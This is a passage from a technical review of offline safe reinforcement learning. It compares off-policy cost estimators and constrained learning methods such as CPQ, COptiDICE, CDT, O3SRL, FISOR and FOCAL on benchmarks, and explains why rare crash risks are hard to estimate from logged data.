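The obvious way to extend this to episodes with many steps is to multiply the kernel weights across steps. With the flat kernel and one control, a record has a 10% chance of being close enough at each step, so only 1% of two-step episodes count, and a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of 20-step episodes.

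Kallus and Uehara prove that the mean squared error of a doubly robust estimator with multiplied weights falls in proportion to n^(−4/(H+4)) for n episodes of H steps. With 20 steps, halving the root mean squared error takes 4,096 times as much data. This is worse than the curse of horizon for stochastic policies, where four times as much data still halves the error.

Their solution is to weight states instead of episodes, as Liu and colleagues do, but with a separate state ratio v_t for each step t. For an episode without discounting, the estimate is

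V̂(s₀) + Σ v_t(s_t) · k((a_t − π(s_t))/h) / (h · π_b(a_t | s_t)) · [ c_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ].

Each term contains only one kernel weight, and the squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/5) for any fixed episode length H. The constant factor in this error grows with H⁴, which is polynomial instead of exponential. The result requires Q̂ and the estimates of the state ratios and logging density to be sufficiently accurate. It also assumes that costs and transitions vary smoothly with the action.

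The doubly robust correction reduces the estimate's variance because it replaces the average squared cost in the variance formula with the variance of the cost around its prediction. This helps little when crashes are rare. If the one-step crash probability is 0.05, the average squared cost is 0.05 and the variance of the cost is 0.0475, so the standard error falls by only 2.5%.

The correction doesn't necessarily remove the bias at a threshold either. Kallus and Uehara analyse two versions of it in detail, and for the robot at speed 0.93 both would give 0.03 on average, even with a perfect Q-function. One starts from the average prediction over the whole window. The other compares each nearby journey with the prediction for speed 0.93, although many of those journeys were below the threshold. Kallus and Zhou proposed a version that compares each journey with the prediction for its own speed,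 so it would give the correct 0.05, but only if Q̂ has learned the jump.

Kallus and Uehara's experiment used 20-step episodes with one state variable and one control, and ran 100 repetitions with 200 to 800 logged episodes. It tested estimates of the policy gradient, the direction in which to change a policy to improve it, but not estimates of a policy's value. A state-weighted method was clearly the most accurate at estimating the gradient.

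### How fitted Q evaluation extrapolates

Fitted Q evaluation needs no kernel, but its targets may require predictions at actions far from any in the log. If the logged speeds stop at 0.9, every recorded cost is zero, so fitted Q evaluation would most likely predict zero cost at speed 0.93, the same problem it has on the combination lock. The kernel estimate is also zero, but its low average weight gives the analyst a warning that the regression doesn't provide.

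The threshold is also a problem for the regression, even when the log covers all speeds. With one decision per journey, fitted Q evaluation simply predicts crashes from speed. A straight line fitted to the uniform log predicts a cost of 0.0135 at speed 0.93, which is further from the true 0.05 than the kernel estimate. A decision tree could represent the jump at the threshold exactly, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the function class. For a neural network, that accuracy is difficult to judge in advance.

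### Learning the shape of the kernel

Lee and colleagues (a different group from Le and colleagues) combine the two approaches in a method called KMIFQE. It keeps the repeated regressions but uses only actions from the log. Each record must include the next logged action a′, and the target is c + γQ(s′, a′). The method draws records for training with a probability proportional to their kernel weight

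k((a′ − π(s′))/h) / (hᵈ · π_b(a′ | s′)),

so it mostly learns from records where the next action was close to the candidate's. Since each target involves only one weight, nothing multiplies over the steps of an episode.

The smoothing error still carries over from one step to the next. Lee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the final error in the Q-function is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest smoothing error of a single step. This factor is 99 when γ = 0.99.

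When actions have many dimensions, bias makes up most of the error, even at the best bandwidth. The method reduces this bias by changing the window's shape while keeping its volume fixed. It stretches the window in directions where the Q-function has little curvature and narrows it in directions where the curvature is high. If the Q-function curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the right shape can cancel the main part of the bias.

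This approach relies on the Q-function being smooth in the action, so it can go wrong when the cost jumps at a threshold. The robot's crash cost has no curvature at speed 0.93, so an exact calculation would wrongly imply that stretching along the speed direction is harmless. A neural network would probably smooth the jump and show some curvature, but not necessarily enough.

### How the two families compare in tests

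Lee and colleagues compared KMIFQE with fitted Q evaluation and SR-DICE, which estimates occupancy ratios. They tested the methods on a pendulum task with an extra control that had no effect, and on simulated walking and running robots. The candidate policies were deterministic. The pendulum log had 500,000 transitions, and the other logs had a million each. The table shows the root mean square error in the estimated reward per step, over ten repetitions.

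| Task | KMIFQE | SR-DICE | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with an irrelevant control | 0.115 | 1.641 | 8.126 |
| Hopper | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.083 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.080 | 2.784 | 1.637 |
| Walker2d | 0.032 | 0.273 | 241.3 |
| Ant | 1.800 | 1.996 | 3.219 |
| Humanoid | 0.246 | 1.285 | 8.860 |

Learning the kernel's shape helped in every task in the table. On the pendulum, it reduced the error from 0.250 to 0.115 because the window could widen along the irrelevant control. The very large error on Walker2d suggests that the repeated regressions diverged.

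Fitted Q evaluation was best on HalfCheetah, the only one of the five robot tasks in which an episode can't end early. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Q-function there changes slowly with the action, which would make extrapolation safer. If they are right, tasks that end in a crash are harder for fitted Q evaluation. But the evidence is mixed, because the method also did fairly well on Hopper, where a fall ends the episode.

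Six more tests used public datasets whose logging policies had to be estimated. Fitted Q evaluation again had a much lower error on one HalfCheetah dataset, 0.080 against 0.418 for KMIFQE. The two methods were about equal on a Hopper dataset, and KMIFQE had the lower average error on the other four. The comparison may favour KMIFQE, since its developers tuned one of its settings by grid search and took the settings of the other methods from an earlier paper. All the tests measured reward, so they don't show how well either method estimates a crash probability.

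Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, ran a broader comparison of how well estimators choose policies for a trial, which included four continuous-control tasks with 10,000 logged episodes each. They used kernel weights in per-decision importance sampling and in the doubly robust estimator, and compared both with fitted Q evaluation and methods based on occupancy ratios. An estimator's score is higher when it selects a policy that beats the logging policy, and lower when the selected policies vary widely in quality.

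The best estimator varied by task. On Hopper, an occupancy-ratio method ranked first, and fitted Q evaluation ranked last because it overestimated the value of poor policies. With a safety cost, the corresponding error would be to underestimate the cost of a dangerous policy.

These conditions favoured importance weighting. The candidates were stochastic, so ordinary density ratios existed, and Kiyohara and colleagues knew the logging probabilities. They also shortened the episodes to avoid extreme weights, cutting Hopper from 1,000 steps to 30.

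## How do later methods learn constrained policies with continuous actions?

Later methods train a neural network, the actor, that takes a state and outputs an action such as a steering angle. A learned Q-function, the critic, estimates how good each action is. Training shifts the actor's parameters θ in the direction that raises the estimated value of its own action:

θ ← θ + η · ∇_θ π_θ(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a), at a = π_θ(s).

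This step replaces the search over all actions in fitted Q iteration with one gradient per record. Training the critic requires no search either, because its regression targets have the same form as in fitted Q evaluation.

Gradient ascent can still stop at a local maximum of the Q-function, and it moves the actor towards any unlogged actions whose value the critic overestimates. The methods below therefore all keep the policy near the logged actions.

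Cost evaluation changes too. The 2019 method ran fitted Q evaluation from scratch on every new policy. The simplest actor-critic version keeps a single cost critic and updates it slightly after each small change to the policy. It then adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (V̂_c(π) − κ)).

Two common baselines, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, add this rule to existing offline learners. BCQ makes small adjustments to actions drawn from a model of the logged data, and BEAR penalises the policy for diverging from the logging policy. Both take little compute, but their cost estimate always lags behind the changing policy.

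### Blocking actions that look unsafe

Xu and colleagues argue that a cost critic plus a divergence penalty is a poor combination. It imposes two conditions on the policy:

E[Q_c(s, π(s))] ≤ κ and D(π, π_b) ≤ ξ.

If the log mixes safe and unsafe driving, a policy that stays close to the log must sometimes drive unsafely. Suppose half the logged actions in every state are safe and half are unsafe, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A policy that takes only the safe actions has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the tolerance ξ is 0.1, the policy must take unsafe actions at least 28% of the time. Raising ξ to ln 2 allows the policy to take only safe actions, but it also lets the policy take actions that are rare in the log much more often.

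One could instead delete the unsafe episodes and imitate the rest. Both conditions can then hold, but the learner loses the high-reward parts of the deleted episodes. A better policy might combine a fast stretch from an unsafe episode with a careful stretch from a safe one.

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the alternative that Xu and colleagues propose, has three steps. The first raises the cost estimates of actions outside the data. The cost critic minimises

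E[(Q_c(s, a) − target)²] − α · E[Q_c(s, a_out)],

where the target is the usual c + γQ_c(s′, π(s′)) and a_out is an action that looks unlike those in the log. If each state-action pair has its own adjustable value, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q_c(s, a) = target + (α/2) · ν(a | s)/π_b(a | s),

where ν is the distribution of the outside actions. The increase is therefore largest for actions that the logging policy rarely took. An action with ν = 0.5 and π_b = 0.01 gets an increase of 25α at every update.

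To find the outside actions, the method first trains a conditional variational autoencoder. One of its two networks compresses an action into a short code, and the other reconstructs the action from the code and the state. Training pushes the codes of logged actions towards a standard normal distribution. The method then samples actions from the current policy and raises the estimated cost of those whose codes diverge from that distribution by more than a threshold. The weight α stops growing once the estimated cost of these actions passes 1.5 times the limit.

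The second step trains the reward critic with a modified Bellman operator:

T_P Q_r(s, a) = r + γ · E[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ) · Q_r(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π.

The indicator 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the update counts future reward only from next actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. The third step trains the actor to maximise 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ) · Q_r(s, a).

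The cost critic thus replaces the separate evaluation, but only as a pass-or-fail test on single actions. The method doesn't need a multiplier on the safety cost. Xu and colleagues tried one in preliminary experiments and found that it worked badly, because the raised estimates also spread to nearby actions in the data.

Replacing the value of a blocked action with zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which the method assumes. In the racing game, where the driver loses points at every time step, a value of zero could make an unsafe action look better than a slow, safe one.

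The test is also stricter than the original limit. The two-decision robot that always drives fast has an expected cost of 0.02 from the depot but 0.2 once it has reached ice. Its average cost meets a limit of 0.05, but CPQ would still block fast driving on the ice. The accompanying theorem shows that the estimated cost ends up within the limit, but it does not bound the true cost.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the safety cost and a limit of 30. Each log had two million records, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ met the limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. Xu and colleagues also extended the 2019 method to continuous actions, using the fitted Q iteration that Antos, Munos and Szepesvári had published in 2007. This extension diverged on all three robots, which they attribute to value errors at actions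 outside the data. Torque is a cost at every step, so the test does not involve rare failures.

### Choosing visit frequencies directly

COptiDICE, which Lee, Paduraru and colleagues published in 2022, does not start from a policy at all. It looks for the best occupancy ratio, w(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a). The problem is then:

maximise E_μ[w · r] − α · E_μ[f(w)] subject to E_μ[w · c] ≤ (1 − γ)κ.

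The function f penalises weights far from 1, which keeps the solution near the data. Another condition requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Without it, the optimiser could put all its weight on high-reward states that no policy can reach that often.

With the simple penalty f(w) = ½(w − 1)², the best weights have a closed form:

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + A(s, a)/α), with A(s, a) = r − λc + γ · E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

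The multiplier for the balance of visits, ν(s), behaves like a value function, so A measures how much better an action is than what is typical in that state, after the penalty on its cost. With α = 1, a record with an advantage of 1 counts double, and a record with an advantage of −1 or less gets zero weight. The actor then imitates the logged actions using these weights. No step requires a maximum over actions or a prediction for actions missing from the log.

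The same weights provide the cost estimate, E_μ[w · c]/(1 − γ), so there is no separate evaluation. However, this estimate is for the policy implied by the weights, which the actor may imitate imperfectly.

COptiDICE constrains an upper bound on the cost rather than the estimate, because an optimiser tends to select weights whose estimated cost is too low by chance. The bound is the largest cost obtainable by reweighting the logged records within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose every journey involves one decision, all the weights w are 1, and 2% of the logged journeys ended in a crash. With a permitted divergence of 0.01, the bound is about 4.3%. If the log contains no crashes, the bound is zero, because reweighting cannot add crashes to the log.

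Polosky, Da Silva and colleagues published Constrained Offline Policy Optimization in the same year as COptiDICE. Liu and colleagues group the two methods together because both formulate the constrained problem in terms of corrections to the visit frequencies.

### Giving the policy a cost budget

A method that compares an estimated cost with a fixed limit is sensitive to bias in that estimate. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) contrast this with reward in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Overestimating every reward by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best, but underestimating every cost by the same amount can let an unsafe policy pass and will make the multiplier on cost too small.

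The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) avoids estimating a policy's cost. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes as input recent states and actions, along with the reward and safety cost still to come in the episode. It learns to predict the logged action. In a finished episode, the remaining reward and cost are sums over the remaining steps, so training is ordinary supervised learning. At deployment, the user supplies a target reward and a cost budget, and the system reduces both as the episode goes on. The user can change the budget without retraining.

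A user can also request an impossible combination, such as a very high reward with no safety cost. To handle this, the method adds training examples that pair such requests with the best logged episode within the cost budget.

This procedure never checks the policy's expected cost. The network learns from the log which actions keep to the budget, and in a random environment it can favor actions that did so only by luck. In the three-speed robot's log, about 98 of the 100 fast journeys ended without a crash, and only those journeys match a request for a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. A policy that imitates them always drives fast and breaks the limit. Liu and colleagues assume in their analysis that some policy can reliably reproduce any logged episode, and they acknowledge that lucky starts can make a dataset misleading.

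They also propose a measure of how hard a dataset is. The measure, ε, is the highest reward among logged episodes within the limit minus the highest reward among episodes at or above it. If ε is large and positive, ordinary offline learning may be enough, because the most rewarding episodes are already safe. On the frozen lake, ε is 1 if the log contains successes and falls, since a safe episode can reach the goal and a fall earns nothing. For the robot with three speeds, ε depends on whether a logged fast journey happened to crash. If the reward does not depend on arriving safely, every fast journey earns 4, so a single crash on a fast journey makes ε 0.

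SaFormer, by Zhang and colleagues, also conditions a sequence model on the remaining cost budget. It generates several candidate actions, removes those it classifies as unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest expected reward. The safety check again requires a learned estimate of future cost.

### The 2019 game with a few fixed multipliers

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to the game between a policy and a multiplier. Their method, O3SRL, gives the policy learner the reward

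r′ = r − λ · (c − (1 − γ)κ).

The discounted sum of (1 − γ)κ over an endless episode is κ, so the expected discounted sum of r′ is the Lagrangian, V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − κ).

O3SRL needs only the value of the Lagrangian at the multiplier it has just used, whereas the 2019 update needed the excess V̂_c(π) − κ separately. O3SRL restricts the multiplier λ to K fixed values, for example 0, 0.5, 1.12, 2.5 and 5, and treats the choice among them as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which one repeatedly picks from several options and learns only the result of the option picked.

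The bandit algorithm, EXP3, keeps a probability P(λ) for each multiplier. After each round it changes the entry for the multiplier just used,

P(λ) ← P(λ) · exp(−η · Ṽ/P(λ)),

and rescales all the entries so that they add up to 1. Dividing by P(λ) makes up for the fact that unlikely multipliers get fewer updates. Ṽ is the offline learner's estimate of the Lagrangian. For a policy over the limit, a larger λ gives a lower Lagrangian, so large multipliers gain probability relative to small ones. For a policy under the limit, the opposite happens.

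Chemingui and colleagues say that this removes the need for off-policy evaluation, but it removes only the separate evaluation runs. In each round, the 2019 method makes two calls to a policy learner and four to an evaluator, while O3SRL makes one call to a policy learner. Ṽ is still an estimate, made from the log, of the value of a policy that did not produce the log. Their theorem assumes that Ṽ is correct on average, and the paper does not explain how the tested version computes it. If the critic provides it, the critic's errors about unlogged actions will also distort the choice of multiplier.

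They also claim that errors from repeated evaluation can grow exponentially over the rounds. The 2019 analysis gives no reason to expect this, because each run of fitted Q evaluation starts over from the logged data and the final error depends on an average over rounds.

According to the theorem, the distance from equilibrium is of the order of the offline learner's error plus √(K/T) + 1/K, where T is the number of rounds. With the best choice of K, the part that depends on T shrinks as T^(−1/3). Halving that part takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for a method that adjusts λ continuously.

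However, the proof has a gap. EXP3's guarantee requires the outcome for every option to be fixed before the algorithm draws one, but O3SRL adapts the policy after the draw. Suppose the three-speed robot can use the multipliers 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the learner finds the best policy each time. At 100 the robot always drives fast, with a Lagrangian of 2.5. At 150 it always drives at medium speed, with a Lagrangian of 2.6. The other three multipliers give higher values, so EXP3 comes to choose 100 most often and the robot breaks the limit. If the algorithm had compared the multipliers on the fast policy, 150 would have had the lower Lagrangian, at 1.75, and would have gained probability.

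The version that Chemingui and colleagues tested is less exposed to this problem. Each round starts from the previous policy and takes only ten gradient steps, so one draw hardly changes the policy. To save memory, this version returns the last policy instead of the mixture, but the theorem covers only the mixture.

The main tests used TD3+BC to learn the policy. This actor-critic method adds a penalty to the actor's objective based on the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action. Implicit Q-learning, another offline learner, also stayed within the limit on the four tasks where it was tested, with slightly lower rewards.

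### Separating avoidable from unavoidable danger

Zheng and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 with FISOR, which is based on whether any policy could avoid every future violation from a given state. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain and build on this idea in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*.

Let h(s) be −1 in a state without safety cost and 25 in a state with one. The hazard of a state is the highest h on the path ahead under the policy that keeps this maximum lowest. If the hazard is at most zero, the state is feasible, meaning that some policy can avoid all violations from there. A hazard critic learns this quantity from logged transitions, with the target

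(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max(h(s), V_h(s′)).

Asymmetric regression trains V_h(s) to approximate the lowest hazard among the actions logged in state s, which avoids evaluating actions that are not in the data. The policy maximises reward in feasible states and minimises constraint violation elsewhere. The hazard critic replaces the cost evaluation, and the method needs no multiplier or cost limit.

This formulation is meant to enforce strict, per-step safety, but the regression averages over random outcomes. If an action leads to a crash with probability p and otherwise to permanent safety, its average target with γ = 0.99 is −1 + 25.74p, which is negative whenever p is below about 3.9%. The robot's fast journey, which has a 2% crash risk, would therefore count as feasible.

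FISOR generates actions with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps. It trains this model to imitate logged actions, weighting each one exponentially by its estimated advantage. Keswani and colleagues point out that this weighting magnifies errors in the estimate. If the weight is exp(A/τ) and the estimate of A is too high by 2τ, the logged action counts about 7.4 times as much as it should.

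Their own method, FOCAL, uses a conditional variational autoencoder as the actor. Let â be the network's reconstruction of a logged action a. Training minimises one of two losses:

feasible: ‖a − â‖² − λ_r · Q_r(s, â)

infeasible: ‖a − â‖² + λ_h · Q_h(s, â)

Each record thus affects the policy through only one critic, and training ignores records for which the hazard estimates of the state and the action disagree. At deployment the network generates several actions, 16 in one experiment, and varies them less when the state seems close to danger. The method discards actions with a positive estimated hazard and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest estimated hazard. A run of 1,000 steps on a simulated walking robot took 1.43 seconds, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

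### Results on a shared benchmark

Most of these methods have been tested on DSRL, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It has 38 simulated tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine driving tasks from MetaDrive. Online learning algorithms with varying cost limits produced the benchmark's logs, which hold more than 75,000 episodes, so the logs include many episodes from policies trained to be safe. Real logs may lack this advantage.

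In the standard test, researchers train a policy on the log and run it in the simulator for 20 episodes. They repeat this with three random seeds and divide the average cost by the limit, counting the policy as safe if the result is at most 1. They also rescale reward so that 0 matches the worst logged episode and 1 the best.

The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit. The 2023 column covers the 29 robot tasks and averages each score over three limits between 10 and 80. The 2025 results come from Chemingui and colleagues, who used the Bullet tasks with a limit of 5. The 2026 results come from Keswani and colleagues, who used a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere.

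| Method | 2023 (29 tasks) | 2025 (8 tasks) | 2026 (26 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating only safe episodes | 23 | 1 | not tested |
| BCQ-Lag | 7 | not tested | 1 |
| BEAR-Lag | 5 | 1 | not tested |
| CPQ | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| CDT | 14 | 2 | 10 |
| FISOR | not tested | 6 | 26 |
| O3SRL | not tested | 8 | not tested |
| FOCAL | not tested | not tested | 26 |

The columns use different limits and tasks, so they do not show a trend for any one method. The two recent tables also give different results for the same methods and tasks. With the same limit of 5, FISOR's cost on a simulated drone task was 2.52 times the limit in the 2025 table and 0.55 times in the 2026 table. CPQ's cost on a car task was 0.20 times the limit in one table and 10.49 times in the other. Differences in code, settings or random variation in training can evidently determine whether a method stays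 within the limit.

The results also depend on which tasks are tested. In another test, with a limit of 10, FISOR's safety costs were about 15 and 18 times the limit on two circle-driving tasks that are not among the 26 in the 2026 table. O3SRL stayed within the limit on six of the seven tasks in that test.

A method can also pass a task even though one of its trained policies exceeds the cost limit. In the drone task, O3SRL's average cost across three seeds was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two policies must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit. FOCAL's figures on one car task, 0.65 and 1.10, likewise imply that at least one policy had nearly twice the limit. Someone who trains a single policy therefore could not tell from the average whether that policy stays within the limit.

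All these scores come from running the finished policies in a simulator, so they measure the policies' actual costs. None of the three tables gives the cost that a method predicted from the logs before the simulator run, so readers cannot tell whether the safe policies' costs were estimated accurately.

With the multiplier capped at 5, O3SRL met the cost limit on all eight tasks. With a cap of 2, it exceeded the limit on five of them, once by a factor of 13. Updating the multiplier every 100 gradient steps instead of every ten led to costs of 3.7 and 4.9 times the limit on the two drone tasks. Chemingui and colleagues object to using one fixed multiplier because choosing it would require trials in the environment. The same objection applies to the cap and the update interval, so someone with only logged data would need a reliable off-policy cost estimate to choose them.

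Liu and colleagues also varied the number of training episodes. Most methods had lower costs with more episodes, and BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data. In another test, they relabelled high-cost episodes as having low cost and high reward, and these made up to 10% of the episodes. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this sharply reduced CPQ's reward and raised its cost.

### Objections and replies

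Critics often object that multipliers make training unstable. Xu and colleagues found that BEAR-Lag's two multipliers, one for safety and one for staying near the data, rose in turn until the reward hardly influenced the policy. The 2019 method averages out such swings by returning a mixture of policies, which a method that returns only the last policy can't do.

The benchmark's versions of BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag already update the multiplier on the safety cost with a more careful rule from control engineering, based on the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the recent change in the excess. They still performed poorly. CDT and FISOR have no such multiplier, and O3SRL restricts it to a few values.

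The experiments do not establish whether the bandit algorithm accounts for O3SRL's good results, because they did not include TD3+BC with an ordinary multiplier update. On one drone task with a safety cost limit of 5, TD3+BC with the multiplier fixed at the second-largest value had a reward of 0.47 and no safety cost, while O3SRL had a reward of 0.49 and a cost of 0.23 times the limit. The bandit helped more at a limit of 40, raising the reward from 0.52 to 0.65 while staying within the limit.

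Another objection is that safe offline methods are too cautious to be useful. CPQ is the clearest example, with zero or negative normalised reward on all 12 tasks where it met the cost limit in the 2026 table. Xu and colleagues had noticed that their method sometimes misclassifies logged actions as outside the data and raises their estimated cost, and they suggested detecting outside actions more accurately.

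FISOR is less extreme but also gives up reward, because it is designed to avoid every violation, even when the limit allows some. In the 2026 table, its average reward on the eight Bullet tasks was 0.39, compared with 0.54 for FOCAL. On the driving tasks, however, FOCAL had about the same reward as FISOR (0.35 and 0.36) but nearly three times the safety cost.

Many of the older methods perform poorly when the cost limit is small. Five extra units of cost add an eighth to the normalised cost at a limit of 40 but double it at a limit of 5. Imitation also works less well at a low limit because fewer logged episodes count as safe. Imitating only safe episodes met the limits on 23 of 29 tasks in 2023, but on only one of eight at a limit of 5. O3SRL, FISOR and FOCAL did much better at that limit.

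A limit of 5 is still lenient compared with many real requirements. If each unsafe step costs 1, it allows five unsafe steps per episode, while the delivery robot may crash only once in 200 journeys. Three seeds with 20 episodes each would be far too few to check the robot's limit, even in a simulator. A robot that always drives fast crashes once in 50 journeys, four times the allowed rate, but has a 30% chance of completing 60 test journeys without a crash.

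## Why are rare unsafe outcomes hard to estimate from logged data?

Crashes are rare, so even testing a policy directly takes many journeys. Estimating its crash rate from logged data requires journeys on which the logging policy did what the candidate policy would do, in a situation where that was dangerous, and crashed. Such journeys are rarer than crashes overall, and a very large log may contain none.

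### How the rarities multiply

The expected number of relevant failures in a log of n journeys is

n × P(reaching the risky state) × P(taking the risky action there) × P(failure after that action).

Suppose that, under the logging policy, a delivery robot meets ice on one journey in 100, drives fast on ice one time in 100, and crashes one time in 50 when it does. Only two journeys in a million then end in such a crash. A log of 10,000 journeys would contain 0.02 of these crashes on average, and a log of 500,000 would contain one. A candidate policy that always drives fast on ice would crash this way once in 5,000 journeys, a hundred times as often.

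No single change to the log would fix all of these problems. A riskier logging policy would record more fast driving on ice, but even one that always drove fast there would average only two crashes in 10,000 journeys. The weather mainly determines how often the robots meet ice, though a cautious operator can make ice even rarer in the log by keeping them indoors on freezing days.

### How large the error is

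It helps to start with a direct test, in which the candidate itself drives n journeys and each fails independently with probability p. The number of failures has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the observed frequency of failure has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends almost entirely on how many failures there are. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means 20,000 journeys if the failure probability is 0.005 and 100 million if it is one in a million.

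The relative error matters because limits on rare events are small. An error of 0.01 is minor when the limit is 0.1, as on the frozen lake, but it is twice the delivery robot's limit of 0.005.

With logged data, the estimate is the average of w·C, where w is a journey's importance weight and C is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Its variance is

(E[w²·C] − p²)/n.

The average is over the log, and one factor of w turns it into an average over the candidate's own journeys. So E[w²·C] equals p·w̄, where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that the candidate would have. For small p the relative error is then about

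√(w̄/(np)).

For estimating the rate of a rare unsafe outcome, a log of n journeys is about as informative as n/w̄ journeys driven by the candidate. The three-speed robot's log has 10,000 journeys, and the always-fast candidate has a weight of 100 on every fast journey, so w̄ is 100. The log is therefore about as informative as 100 journeys driven by the candidate, with two expected crashes. The estimated crash rate averages 0.02, with a standard error of 0.014, or 71% of that average.

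As with the kernel estimates, a better model of the crash risk would barely reduce this error. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) splits the variance of an importance-weighted estimate into parts due to random outcomes, random situations and the logging policy's random choice of actions. A doubly robust correction, which uses such a model, reduces only the part due to the choice of actions. For the fast candidate, that part is 2% of the variance, and the other 98% comes from the randomness of the crashes.

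### When the estimate is exactly zero

Each logged journey has a 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 probability of being fast and ending in a crash. The probability that a log of 10,000 journeys contains no such crash is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. The table shows what an analyst would find in different logs.

| Fast crashes in the log | Probability | Estimated cost | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
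| 0 | 13.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 0.04 or more | 0.020 or more |

In the top row, a policy whose true cost is four times the limit has an estimated cost of exactly 0. The estimated standard error is also 0, because it depends on the spread of the weighted costs, which are all 0. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0 to 0, making the policy look perfectly safe and the estimate perfectly precise.

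In the other rows too, the estimate and its standard error rise and fall together, so an estimate that is too low also looks more precise than it is. A nominal 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contains the true cost in only about 86% of such logs. Nearly all the logs where the interval misses the true cost contain no fast crash.

The usual refinements do not help. A self-normalised estimate is still zero, because it divides zero by the sum of the weights. A doubly robust estimate can start from the correct prediction of 0.02 and still end at zero, because 100 fast journeys without a crash produce a correction of exactly −0.02. Resampling the log to measure how much the estimate varies doesn't help either, because no resample can contain a crash that the log lacks. The effective sample size is still about 100, which doesn't reveal the problem because it measures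 the number of records, regardless of how many are failures.

Searching over many policies makes a learner more likely to choose a risky action whose estimated cost is zero only because the log contains no crashes for it. Suppose ten actions are as risky and as rarely logged as fast driving. The chance that at least one of them has no recorded crash is about 77%. If their rewards are similar, a learner that maximises r − λc will choose an action with no recorded crash.

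### What regression does with rare costs

Fitted Q evaluation can use more of the recorded crashes than importance sampling. On the icy road, it used 38 instead of two. But its regressions minimise squared error over records that nearly all have a cost of zero.

In the three-speed log, a model that predicts zero cost at every speed has a mean squared error of 0.00089. A model with the exact crash probability for each speed has a mean squared error of 0.000885, only 0.5% lower. No model can remove most of the error, because it comes from not knowing which journeys will crash. A penalty on complexity, or a rule that stops training when improvement slows, could easily prevent a model from achieving that 0.5% reduction.

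Fitting a restricted function class can also underestimate the cost of crashes. Suppose the analyst codes the speeds as 0, 1 and 2 and fits a straight line to all 10,000 records, including the fast journeys. Because 99% of the records are slow or medium, they largely determine the line. Its average prediction for fast driving is 0.0035, which is about a sixth of the true cost and below the limit of 0.005. With a log a hundred times as long, the prediction would vary less, but its average would be the same.

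If each record includes many details, such as time of day and parcel weight, a very flexible model may learn a high cost only for the exact circumstances of the few recorded crashes. It then predicts almost no cost for similar journeys.

Part of the difficulty comes from using squared error. Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, point out that fitted Q evaluation is equivalent to maximum likelihood with a bell curve of fixed width around each prediction. A bell curve poorly describes an outcome that is almost always 0 and occasionally 1. Logarithmic loss, which corresponds to maximum likelihood for a yes-or-no outcome, penalises low predictions for crashes much more strongly. If a model predicts 0.0035 for fast driving and is correct at the other speeds, its squared error is 0.3% above the minimum, but its logarithmic loss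 is 2.8% above. The larger gap makes the mistake easier to detect, provided the log contains some crashes at high speed.

Errors also spread backwards over the steps of an episode. Only the last record before a crash contains the cost of 1. For earlier records, the expected cost of a later crash comes from the previous round's predictions, a procedure known as bootstrapping. In the two-decision example, if the regression estimates the cost of driving fast on ice as 0.05 instead of 0.2, the estimate at the depot becomes 0.005 instead of 0.02, which is also too low by a factor of four.

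Smoothing can also accumulate. If each round of regression recovers only 90% of a rare cost, the estimate after twenty rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the true value. The estimate would then understate a serious danger as a minor one while the policy still has time to avoid it.

### Evidence from cost critics

Experiments with learned cost critics show this kind of underestimation. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tested an actor-critic method called COX-Q. The method is off-policy because it reuses records from its earlier policies, but it also collects new data online throughout training.

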